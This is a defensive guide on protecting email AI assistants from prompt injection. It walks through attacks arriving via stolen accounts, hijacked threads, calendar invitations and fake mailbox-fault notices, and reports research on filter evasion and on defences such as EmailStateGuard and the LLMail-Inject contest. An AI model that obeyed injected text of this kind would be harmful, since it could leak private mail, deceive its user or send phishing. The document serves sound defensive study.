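Fixed rules can't identify a stolen account, but a model might detect that Marta Lind has never before asked for a list of the furniture maker's other suppliers. It therefore makes sense to let the model's reading of a message trigger a request for a person's approval, even when the software trusts the message, but not to let it raise the message's tier.

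## How hostile text arrives from trusted senders

Sender tiers keep a stranger's words away from the assistant's tools as long as those words arrive in the stranger's own mail. But an outsider can also break into a correspondent's account, reply within a real conversation, get a colleague to forward a message, or enter text into a service that emails it out. All of these messages can pass DMARC because they come from the domain in the From line.

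### A stolen account

In January 2026 Microsoft described a campaign against energy companies that began with a phishing email from an organisation the targets trusted. The attackers had probably already taken over the sending address. The subject line resembled a SharePoint file-sharing notice, and the link required the reader to sign in. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attackers then created inbox rules to keep their access and avoid notice, and used their victims' identities to send large-scale phishing to colleagues and outsiders.

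If the attackers controlled Marta Lind's account, their mail would pass every check and the sorting procedure would return KNOWN. Mail from a stolen account at the furniture maker would also count as KNOWN, because the procedure treats mail from a signed-in account as internal.

The limits on known senders still apply, so the thief might get a routine reply but not a payment or a private file.

Microsoft's advice to the victims can help in deciding when to lift the suspension of a stolen address. The victim has to reset the password, revoke session cookies (the tokens that keep a browser signed in) and delete the attackers' inbox rules. Resetting the password isn't enough because the attackers may still hold session cookies. The furniture maker can ask about these steps when it calls the shipping firm. Emailing Marta to ask whether her account is safe is unreliable, because the thief can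 use an inbox rule to hide the message from her and answer it himself.

Official figures don't show how often hostile text arrives from trusted senders, because they count all business email compromise, including cases where criminals only pose as a known contact. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints of this crime, with losses of $3.05 billion. The law firm Adams and Reese puts the 2024 figures at 21,442 complaints and $2.77 billion. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) notes that criminals frequently break into legitimate accounts, but it doesn't estimate how often. The 2025 report also lists about 4,700 complaints of "account takeover", but these concern criminals who impersonate banks' support staff.

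### A reply within a real thread

A thief with access to a mailbox can continue its owner's conversations. Banner Bank's *You Have the Power to Protect your Business from Email Scammers* warns that scammers hijack existing threads to make their requests look legitimate.

Suppose the purchasing manager has asked Marta about an invoice, and the thief replies from Marta's account with new bank details above the manager's quoted question. The quoted text is genuine and Marta's address is known, so the whole message falls in the known tier, even though the new lines are hostile. Such a message may also fool a model, since the phishing that got past agents in Tan and colleagues' tests tended to read like part of a job already in progress.

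The software should assign a tier to each message rather than let it inherit the tier of its thread. A thief who expects to lose access to Marta's account can copy a conversation and continue it from a lookalike domain. Messages from that domain are cold, even if they quote two years of known mail.

The assistant should also check where its reply would go. An email's Reply-To header can direct replies to a different address from the one in the From line, and DMARC doesn't compare the two. A routine reply to Marta should go only to her recorded address. If the reply would include anyone new to the conversation, the manager should approve it first.

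Neither check helps if the thief keeps using Marta's account and asks for replies there, but the bank details still have to match the supplier's record.

### A colleague's forward

A stranger can get hostile text sent from a trusted account without breaking into it, by asking a helpful employee to pass a note to whoever handles purchasing. The least-trusted-part rule treats an ordinary forward as cold because it contains the stranger's text, but the rule misses the note if the employee pastes it into a message of her own.

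The organisation can catch some of these cases because it already stores the stranger's original email. Before assigning a tier, the software can compare a colleague's message with the organisation's recent cold mail and treat any long matching passage as cold. This misses text that the colleague rewrote or received another way, such as through a messaging app.

Colleagues' assistants make the problem harder. If an assistant in the sales department summarises a stranger's enquiry and a salesperson emails the summary to the purchasing manager, the wording matches nothing the stranger wrote. The summary was cold when the assistant produced it, but that label is lost once the text becomes an ordinary email. An organisation can preserve the label by having its own software add it to a header on internal mail. Its server would have to delete that header from all mail from outside, as it does with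 forged Authentication-Results headers. The salesperson could still copy the summary by hand into a new message, so the software should also keep a copy to compare with later mail.

### Services that mail other people's words

Many companies run services that send notices containing text typed by someone else. These notices pass authentication no matter who typed the text. Because they are automated, the sorting procedure puts them in the authenticated tier at most, but that tier already lets the assistant file messages and make calendar entries without asking.

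| Notice | Who can write part of it | Added check |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitation | the organiser | give the event the organiser's tier, not the service's |
| Shared-file notice | the person sharing the file | look up that person, and give the file its own tier |
| Support-ticket confirmation | anyone who can submit the form | match it with a request that an employee made |
| Newsletter | the publisher, or whoever takes over its mailing account | keep newsletter domains off the list of recognised domains |

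The best-documented attack arrives through calendar invitations. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrated several attacks on Google's Gemini-based assistant. In one, as Brodt and colleagues describe it, the researchers hid instructions in the title of a calendar event they shared with the victim. The instructions told the assistant to wait until the user typed something ordinary, such as "thank you". The assistant then opened Zoom, which streamed video of the victim. *Invitation Is All You Need!* also includes a version that put the instructions in an email's subject line.

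The delay makes it harder to identify what caused the action. A program that checked only the latest message before the app opened would find a polite remark from the user. The session label described earlier avoids this mistake because it drops when the assistant reads the event and stays low when the user says thank you. This works only if the event has a label. The email sorting procedure never runs on an event that reaches the calendar without passing through the inbox, so the organisation has to apply the same tiers to its calendar.

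The email in the energy-sector campaign only imitated a file-sharing notice. An attacker could also share a real file and let the service send a real notice. An assistant that opened the link with the manager's sign-in would bring the whole file into its context. The file therefore needs its own tier, based on who shared it, regardless of the notice's tier.

Support tickets let strangers send mail through a company they have no connection with. Zendesk's customer-service software can accept tickets from unverified users and automatically email a confirmation to whatever address they enter. In January 2026, someone used this to send huge amounts of spam from legitimate domains. TechRadar's *Zendesk tickets hijacked in massive spam campaign* names Discord, Tinder, Riot Games and Dropbox among the companies affected. Malwarebytes' *Spammers abuse Zendesk to flood inboxes with legitimate-looking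 emails, but why?* lists subject lines that include a legal demand and a warning about a sign-in from Romania. The links were genuine, and Malwarebytes could only guess at the purpose, but the subject line could also carry a prompt injection.

Zendesk responded with monitoring and limits, but TechRadar's *A fresh wave of Zendesk spam emails is hitting users* reports that the spam returned. *Zendesk ticketing system requiring email verification effective 03/09/2026*, a notice from the American university RPI, describes a stronger measure. Since 9 March, people who aren't signed in have had to verify their email address before their request becomes an active ticket. The verification email still goes to the address they entered, so this protects the recipient only if that email leaves out the stranger's text. Malwarebytes also advises companies to restrict who may submit tickets and what titles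 they may use.

The furniture maker can't change another company's form, but before the assistant reads the confirmation, it can have its own software check whether an employee opened the ticket.

No attack through newsletters is known, but there has been a warning about them. iTnews' *Google Gemini for Workspace vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* describes a 2025 demonstration published by 0din, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, in which a researcher hid white text on a white background in an email. When the user clicked to summarise the email, Gemini displayed a false security warning with a phone number to call. Marco Figueroa of 0din warned that newsletters, customer databases and automated ticket mail could carry such text, so one compromised account at an online service could reach thousands of people. Software can remove hidden text before the model receives the message,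 but this doesn't work for an injection written in visible text.

### Mail that imitates the mail system

An attacker can also exploit the assistant's trust in the mail system. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu et al., first posted in 2025 as *Control at Stake*) tests emails that imitate technical notices about the mailbox. Each email describes a fake fault that is blocking the user's request and presents the attacker's chosen action as the fix. The model then takes that action to finish the user's task, whereas older attacks usually tell the model to abandon the task or obey a new instruction.

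The controlled test covered six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and four common agent frameworks. Wu and colleagues ran 120 trials for each of four goals.

| Attacker's goal | Successful trials out of 120 | Needs a mailbox tool |
|---|---|---|
| Make the assistant give the user a deceptive answer | 95 | no |
| Obtain private mail | 92 | yes |
| Fill the mailbox with unwanted drafts | 85 | yes |
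| Send phishing from the victim's account | 81 | yes |

The attack worked in 353 of the 480 trials, or 73.54%. The rate ranged from 57.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85.0% on DeepSeek-V3.2. Four older attacks that use stock templates worked 4.58% to 8.13% of the time. The most successful of the other attacks, TAP, refines its text automatically and worked 33.13% of the time. Wu and colleagues refined TAP's text against Vicuna, an older and smaller model, rather than the models under test, so an attacker who adjusted it to the target model might succeed more often.

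Two reviewers read the models' available reasoning in all 353 trials where the emails worked, and in every one the model had accepted the false fault as real. When Wu and colleagues removed the false fault from the emails and kept the rest, the success rate fell to 23.13%, so official-sounding language accounts for only part of the effect. Four popular spam and phishing classifiers each flagged fewer than a tenth of the emails.

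Wu and colleagues attacked 63 email applications from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers publish software and models. They tried to extract invented private mail from test mailboxes. They tested 870 instances, each combining one application with one model and one mail service, and hijacked all of them after fewer than two attempts on average. The 63 instances that use GPT-5.2 with Gmail appear in both halves of the test, so about 807 instances are distinct.

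The 100% figure isn't comparable with the 73.54% because the application test allowed repeated attempts until one worked. The 100% is still more realistic for an attacker who can send another email for free. The sample doesn't show how products such as Copilot would perform, but most of the applications are maintained software, since 50 of the 63 had both an official public page and a history of released versions.

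Wu and colleagues reported the flaws to 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged them. The reports led to 16 CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws. None of those flaws had been fixed when the revised paper appeared, so Wu and colleagues withheld the CVE numbers.

### What the attack means for sender tiers

The attacker needed only the victim's address. An organisation that hid all cold mail from the model would stop the direct version of this attack, however convincing the email was.

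The working scheme is less strict because it lets the assistant read cold mail when the task requires it. One such task is "Check my latest email", a request in the example traces that Wu and colleagues publish. Under the scheme, a model without tools would read the attacker's message, which would prevent the leak, the drafts and the phishing. It would not prevent the deceptive answer, which was the attacker's easiest goal to achieve, but the user would see that answer in a separate summary marked as coming from a stranger.

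Every tier whose mail the assistant reads is still exposed to hostile text. A thief with access to Marta Lind's account could send the same false notice from it, and the assistant would read the notice with its tools available, though within the limits for known senders.

A successful attack can also turn the assistant's owner into a trusted source of hostile text. In 81 trials, the hijacked assistant sent phishing from its owner's mailbox. The attacker doesn't have to steal a password. This mail passes authentication and comes from an address the owner's correspondents may have on record, so if one company fails to contain cold mail, another can receive hostile text at the known tier. Wu and colleagues add that a hijacked assistant can search the mailbox for verification codes, which could give the attacker access to the owner's other accounts.

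### Verifying claims about the mailbox

An assistant has no need to rely on an email for the state of the mailbox, because the mail service can supply it directly. Wu and colleagues built a defence on this principle, called EmailStateGuard, which runs before the assistant uses a tool. It makes two checks:

1. It asks the mail service, over the assistant's authenticated connection, whether the claimed fault exists. The service can report how much storage is in use, for example. If the answer contradicts the email, EmailStateGuard blocks the action.
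2. If the fault is real, it checks whether the tool, the recipient and the scope of the action fit the user's task and are a reasonable response. A full mailbox doesn't justify sending a backup to an unknown address.

The table compares EmailStateGuard with other defences against the same 480 attacks.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 480 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 353 | 73.5% |
| General warnings and markers around email text, four versions | 342 to 350 | 71.3% to 72.9% |
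| Detectors that use a language model, three versions | 334 to 341 | 69.6% to 71.0% |
| Instruction not to act on unverified claims about the mailbox | 291 | 60.6% |
| AlignmentCheck, which compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's goal | 180 | 37.5% |
| Progent, which allows only tool calls that fit the user's task | 128 | 26.7% |
| EmailStateGuard | 0 | 0.0% |

Most of the attacks still worked after the model was warned about the exact trick, because it still had to decide whether the claim was true and had no evidence apart from the email. AlignmentCheck and Progent did better by examining what the agent was about to do, but they still let through actions that looked like part of the user's task.

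The zero is less conclusive than it looks. Wu and colleagues designed EmailStateGuard against their own attack, and the 480 trials used only 120 different emails, each tried on four frameworks. All the trials were attacks, so they don't measure how often the defence would block legitimate work. The first check covers only facts that the mail service holds. It wouldn't catch a false claim that a supplier has changed banks, which the organisation would need to check against another source.

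### Confirming a payment change by another channel

The best way to confirm a supplier's bank account is to contact the supplier through a channel that the email's author doesn't control. The FBI recommends using a secondary channel to verify changes in account information. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* suggests calling a known, verified number and warns against using contact details from the message. The false Gemini warning included a phone number, as a fraudulent invoice might, so that anyone who called it would reach the attacker.

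*Best Practices for Businesses to Detect the BEC Scam* (2023), a guide for bank customers, recommends speaking to the person who made the request. If the request came by phone or fax, it suggests confirming by email to an address known to be correct. Email confirmation is weaker protection if an attacker has taken over the mailbox, because the attacker can confirm the fraudulent request.

A call works against a stolen account if the furniture maker has the right number, because the thief has Marta's mailbox but probably not her telephone. The assistant shouldn't take the number from an email, because the newest signature under Marta's name may be the thief's. Ordinary software should take it from the supplier's record and show it to the employee who makes the call. A thief could also ask the furniture maker to update Marta's phone number, then ask it to change her firm's bank account a month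 later. The furniture maker should therefore confirm a change of phone number too, through the old number or another contact at the firm.

Criminals sometimes take over phone numbers too, by persuading a mobile operator to move a number to their own SIM card. The FBI received 971 complaints about this in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million. That is a small fraction of the losses from business email compromise, and an office landline isn't exposed to this attack.

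The assistant can prepare the confirmation by identifying the request, opening a case and putting the payment on hold. A person should make the call and record the result, and only that record should allow the payment program to use the new account. The assistant shouldn't accept an email that says "confirmed by phone", even from a colleague, because the email is another unverified claim.

### Comparing claims with records

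A call takes time, so the organisation needs a way to choose which messages require one. *Best Practices for Businesses to Detect the BEC Scam* lists changes in a supplier's habits that should prompt questions:

- The supplier used to post its invoices and now emails them.
- It used to accept cheques and now wants a wire transfer.
- A contact who always used a company address asks to move to a personal one.
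- The payment would go to a different account or location from earlier payments.

Software can make most of these comparisons without a language model, because the data is in the payment history and the supplier's record. The result is the same whether the sender is a stranger, Marta or someone using her account. The comparisons don't depend on detecting an injection, so they also work on a message that contains only a false statement.

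Checking an invoice against existing records works only if the attacker can't change those records. In ClawSafety, an agent rejected a fraudulent bank number until the researchers also planted it in other files that the agent checked. The furniture maker should compare invoices with the accounts department's own system, which no email can update, rather than with notes or spreadsheets that the assistant has filed.

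Many claims in ordinary mail can't be checked against a record. If a message from Marta's account moves Thursday's delivery to Friday, the manager can check the shipment's tracking page, but if there isn't one, she will probably accept the message. A false delivery date might lose the workshop a day, so calling to confirm would make sense only if the new date also required a payment, an address change or the release of goods to a different driver.

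## Excluding strangers' mail compared with scanning it

Hiding strangers' mail from the assistant stops any attack that needs only the victim's address, but it hides every enquiry, application and offer from someone new. The main alternative is to let the assistant read all mail but scan it for prompt injections, as Google and Microsoft now do. The choice depends on how much useful mail comes from strangers and how much harm one missed attack could do.

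### What exclusion costs

A message hidden from the assistant is still in the inbox, so the user loses only the assistant's help with it. Exclusion barely affects an agent that confirms orders with a dozen fixed partners. The purchasing manager loses summaries of new suppliers' offers but keeps the assistant's help with most of her daily work. At a sales, recruitment or press address, exclusion hides nearly all the mail the assistant is there to handle. The same is true at a customer support desk, unless most customers write from addresses on file.

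Figures on strangers' share of business mail are scarce and old. *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 370 million emails sent to, from and within a US national laboratory over nearly four years. Over 40% of sender names appeared on only one email, and over 60% on three or fewer. But a rule that flagged new names that never became regular correspondents would have flagged only about 1.1 million messages, less than 1% of the total. That total includes internal and outgoing mail, so strangers' share of incoming outside mail must be higher, and a sales office probably gets far more cold enquiries than a laboratory.

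Exclusion also affects people the organisation knows. If Marta Lind writes from her personal account, the sorting procedure treats her as a cold sender. Among names that appeared on at least 100 emails, 52% appeared with more than one address, sometimes because one person had work and personal accounts or because two people shared a name. About 1.35 million messages came from an address that was new for the sender's name.

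Authentication failures add to the loss. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (Luo, Young and colleagues, 2024) found that only 30.0% of clean outside mail passed DMARC in January 2020. The rate has probably risen since the large mail providers began requiring DMARC records from bulk senders. An organisation can estimate its own loss by running the sorting procedure on a month of stored mail and counting the excluded messages that someone answered.

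Excluding only mail from networks with a bad record would block less legitimate mail, but it would miss many attacks. Over a third of the phishing that Luo and colleagues studied came from highly reputable networks, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, which mostly send harmless mail.

### How Google and Microsoft scan mail

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers that check emails and files for malicious instructions before Gemini, Google's assistant, answers a user's question about them. Gemini leaves out any items that look malicious and answers from the rest, or gives no answer if they all look malicious. Google's page for administrators lists the notices users see, such as "Some content was excluded for security reasons".

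Besides the classifiers, Google uses reminders to keep the model on the user's task, removes suspicious links and asks the user to confirm some risky actions. Gemini doesn't display external images, which blocks the route that EchoLeak used.

According to Google's help page for users, Gemini may not respond at all if one of several emails is malicious. A stranger might exploit this by sending an email that is sure to trigger the classifier, so that the manager gets no summary of her other mail. Excluding cold mail before the scan would prevent that.

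Microsoft scans at an earlier stage. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), Microsoft's email security service treats a message containing an injection as high-confidence phishing and quarantines it before it reaches the mailbox. The feature was in public preview in July 2026, with general release planned for early September. It is on by default for customers with the Plan 2 licence. This scanning should protect any assistant connected to the mailbox. Microsoft's rule for excluding outside mail covers only Copilot, but it also hides mail that arrived long ago.

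A false alarm can do more harm in Microsoft Defender than in Gemini. When Gemini leaves out a harmless email, the user sees a notice and can still find the message in her inbox, but a recruiter may never learn that a job application arrived if Defender quarantines it.

Neither company appears to publish how many injections its scanner catches or how much harmless mail it flags, so an organisation has to rely on public tests of similar tools.

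### The LLMail-Inject challenge

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant. A participant wrote an email, and a simulated user then asked the assistant for a summary or for information on a topic. To succeed, the email had to be among those the assistant retrieved, get past the defence and make the model send a specified text to a specified address. In the hardest of the four settings, the text had to include a profit forecast from another email. Participants knew how each defence worked and learned after each attempt which steps had succeeded.

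The contest had two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, and 839 participants made 461,640 attempts. Fewer than 1% of the attempts succeeded at every step. That rate includes the failures of teams that later succeeded, so the table also shows the share of teams that eventually beat each defence.

The text classifier was a Microsoft product called Prompt Shield. Spotlighting marks outside text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. TaskTracker compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads an email to detect a change of task. The LLM judge is a language model that decides whether an email contains an injection.

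| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before first success | Attacks caught, phase 1 | Attacks caught, phase 2 | Ordinary emails wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | not reported | not a detector | not a detector | not a detector |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% | 89.6% | 4.0% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |
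| All combined | 16.6% | not reported | 99.8% | not reported | 10.0% |

The team figures are for GPT-4o-mini, an older model, in the hardest setting. The averages count only teams that succeeded, and a few very persistent teams raise them. The catch rates come from replaying attacks that had made the assistant call its send tool. For the last column, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the defences on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron.

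The text classifier raised no false alarms on the Enron mail, but it missed more than half of the phase 2 attacks. The combined defences caught nearly all the phase 1 attacks but flagged one ordinary email in ten, which Abdelnabi and colleagues consider too many for real use. No team beat the improved combination on GPT-4o-mini in phase 2.

Filters may also weaken the attacks they miss. In phase 1, about 19% of the detected emails made the model call the send tool, compared with 4% of the undetected ones. Part of this gap arises because some participants were only probing the defences with harmless text. But the gap is also consistent with attackers having to tone down their instructions to avoid detection.

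### Attackers who adapt to a filter

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. For the four that were filters, an automated search repeatedly rewrote the hostile text, using the filter's score as feedback. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

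One text that got past the filters read like an ordinary office instruction. It claimed that company policy required staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain temporary file. Nasr and colleagues conclude that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attacks.

A stranger writing to the furniture maker can't see the score its filter gives his email. But if he knows which product the company uses and can get a copy, he can test and refine his email on that copy before sending it. The 90% figure therefore applies more to a determined attacker than to someone who sends the same untested email to thousands of companies.

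A filter can also become outdated as attacks change. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, trained classifiers on phase 1 of *LLMail-Inject* and tested them on phase 2. They report F1, which combines the share of targets found with the share of flags that are correct, where 1 is perfect. For predicting which emails would get past the contest's defences, F1 fell from 0.821 on a random split of the data to 0.457 on the later attacks. For predicting which would trigger a tool call, it fell from 0.527 to 0.077. These classifiers mostly counted words and phrases, so a more capable detector might stay accurate for longer.

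### Why test scores don't transfer

A vendor's test score may be a poor guide to how well a filter works on another organisation's mail. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen detectors on three collections of attacks, with each detector adjusted to flag 1% of harmless material. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, which includes hostile emails, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. The best detector on AgentDojo caught 82.2% of the attacks in that collection and 37.7% of those in BIPIA. Liu attributes the differences to training data, because detectors work best on text similar in form to what they were trained on. The attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to a detector would lower these rates.

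False alarm rates varied just as much. At their default settings, the detectors flagged from none to over 90% of harmless tool results. PIGuard gave its highest injection score to a routine message confirming a password change, and its false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks.

Making the filter less sensitive doesn't necessarily solve this. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tried every threshold on three detectors and found none that combined good detection with few false alarms on difficult harmless text. The detectors scored some legitimate security documents as almost certain attacks, so an IT department's mail might be wrongly flagged most often.

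Better training examples can reduce false alarms. Hashmi and colleagues' detector flagged 65.2% of a set of harmless texts containing suspicious words before they added similar texts to its training, and 0.6% afterwards. The training and test texts came from the same collection, so the improvement may be smaller on other mail. An organisation should therefore test a filter on its own messages, including harmless ones that discuss passwords or security policy.

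### A worked example

Suppose a shared sales address receives 10,000 cold messages a month, of which 5 are hostile, and its filter catches 90% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. All four numbers are assumed. Each month:

- hostile messages caught: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- hostile messages missed: 5 × 0.10 = 0.5, or one every two months
- harmless messages flagged: 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

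Only about one flagged message in 23 is hostile. A reviewer who opens 22 harmless messages for each hostile one may start releasing flagged messages unread. Ho and colleagues had an even lower proportion of attacks, with fewer than ten known targeted phishing attacks in 370 million emails. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have produced 370,000 false alarms.

The assumed rate of 5 hostile messages in 10,000 may be roughly right. Luo and colleagues counted just over 800,000 delivered phishing emails alongside about 4 billion clean ones from outside senders, or about 2 in 10,000. Their data covers phishing with links in 2020 and early 2021, and there appears to be no similar count for prompt injections. If the true rate is lower, the filter catches fewer attacks but still flags about 100 harmless messages.

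The next table keeps the same mailbox and changes the filter. The middle rows use the rates from *LLMail-Inject*.

| Filter | Hostile messages missed per month | Harmless messages flagged per month |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed filter, 90% caught and 1% wrongly flagged | 0.5 | 100 |
| Text classifier, phase 2 | 2.9 | about 0 |
| LLM judge, phase 2 | 0.2 | 500 |
| All combined, phase 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
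| Assumed filter against attackers who test their mail on it first, 10% caught | 4.5 | 100 |

The text classifier raised no false alarms in 1,000 emails, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 30 messages a month here.

A persistent attacker also gets more than one attempt. If a filter catches each message independently with probability *c*, the chance that at least one of *k* messages gets through is

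1 − *c*ᵏ

If a scanner catches 90% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 65% chance of getting at least one message through in ten attempts and about a 90% chance in 22. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from failures will do better, and one who repeats the same text will do worse. The organisation can reduce the risk by blocking a sender after the first detected attack, though the attacker can switch to another address.

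### What a missed message costs

A hostile message that gets past the filter may still fail against the model. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the contest's attacks without a filter, 22.8% worked on GPT-5 and 47% on GPT-5 mini. Of 500 new attacks that GPT-5.4 wrote using the contest's techniques, 10 worked on GPT-5.2. Newer models may resist more attacks, but attackers can adapt to them.

The expected monthly loss is

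hostile messages read × chance that each succeeds × loss per success

Assume that an attack has a 20% chance of success. If the assistant can send mail, assume that a successful attack leaks a confidential thread and costs $50,000. If it can only summarise, assume that a successful attack misleads someone into a $1,000 mistake. Also assume that the assistant's help with each harmless message is worth $1, or two minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour.

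| Treatment of cold mail | Lost help | Expected loss if the assistant can send mail | Expected loss if it can only summarise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude all of it | $9,995 | $0 | $0 |
| Scan it and admit the rest | $100 | $5,000 | $100 |
| Admit all of it | $0 | $50,000 | $1,000 |

For an assistant that only summarises mail, scanning costs about $200 a month, and even admitting everything is much cheaper than excluding strangers' mail. For one that can also send mail, scanning costs about $5,100 a month, roughly half as much as exclusion. But the $5,000 monthly average represents one $50,000 loss about every ten months, and a small company might reasonably pay more to avoid that.

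The result for the sending assistant also depends heavily on the filter. Let *N* be the number of cold messages, *h* the number of hostile ones, *c* the filter's catch rate, *f* its false-alarm rate, *s* the chance that a missed attack succeeds, *L* the loss if it does and *v* the value of the assistant's help with one message. Exclusion is cheaper than scanning when

*h*(1 − *c*)*sL* > (*N* − *h*)(1 − *f*)*v*

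The left side is the loss from missed attacks, and the right side is the value of the harmless mail that scanning lets through. With the numbers above, excluding strangers' mail loses less than scanning it when the filter catches less than about 80% of attacks. Only one of Liu's fifteen detectors caught more than that on the main AgentDojo test.

### When to exclude, scan or restrict

Excluding strangers' mail suits an agent with fixed partners. If such an agent gets 50 cold messages a month and 5 are hostile, exclusion costs at most $45 in lost help, while scanning would still leave an expected loss of $5,000. The strongest argument for exclusion is that a stranger can't get around it by rewording an email. It also keeps out false statements that contain no instruction. An organisation might reasonably choose it for a busier mailbox too if one leak would be ruinous, or if its product can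 only admit or exclude outside mail.

Scanning can be the main defence for an assistant that only summarises, since a missed attack does limited harm there. Its greatest advantage is that it also covers mail from known senders, which sender tiers let through. If a thief sends a crude injection from Marta Lind's account, a filter may be the only thing that detects it. Scanning mail from every tier therefore makes sense, as long as a clean result never raises a message's tier.

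When strangers' mail is valuable and the assistant has tools, restricted reading is usually best, meaning that a model without tools summarises the mail and a person approves any action. In the worked example, the most likely harm is then a misleading summary, so the expected loss falls from $5,000 to about $100 a month with the same filter. If employees approve 500 replies a month at $1 each, the total monthly cost is about $700, well below that of exclusion or scanning alone. The strongest argument for restricted reading is that it limits the damage even if the filter fails completely, since the expected loss from misleading summaries would still be only $1,000 a month.

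| Mailbox | Suggested treatment of cold mail |
|---|---|
| Agent for fixed partners or internal approvals | exclude |
| Executive with confidential mail | exclude from searches, with restricted reading on request |
| Purchasing manager | restricted reading when the task concerns outside mail |
| Sales, recruitment, press or support | scan, then restricted reading |
| Any mailbox whose assistant only summarises | scan, and show the sender's tier |

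Restricted reading is hardest to apply to a sales desk that wants to answer first enquiries without an employee. Ordinary software could send a fixed acknowledgement, or the model could choose from a few approved replies for the software to send only to the enquirer. A stranger might still trigger the wrong reply, but couldn't add confidential text or another recipient. A custom price quote would still have to wait for an employee.
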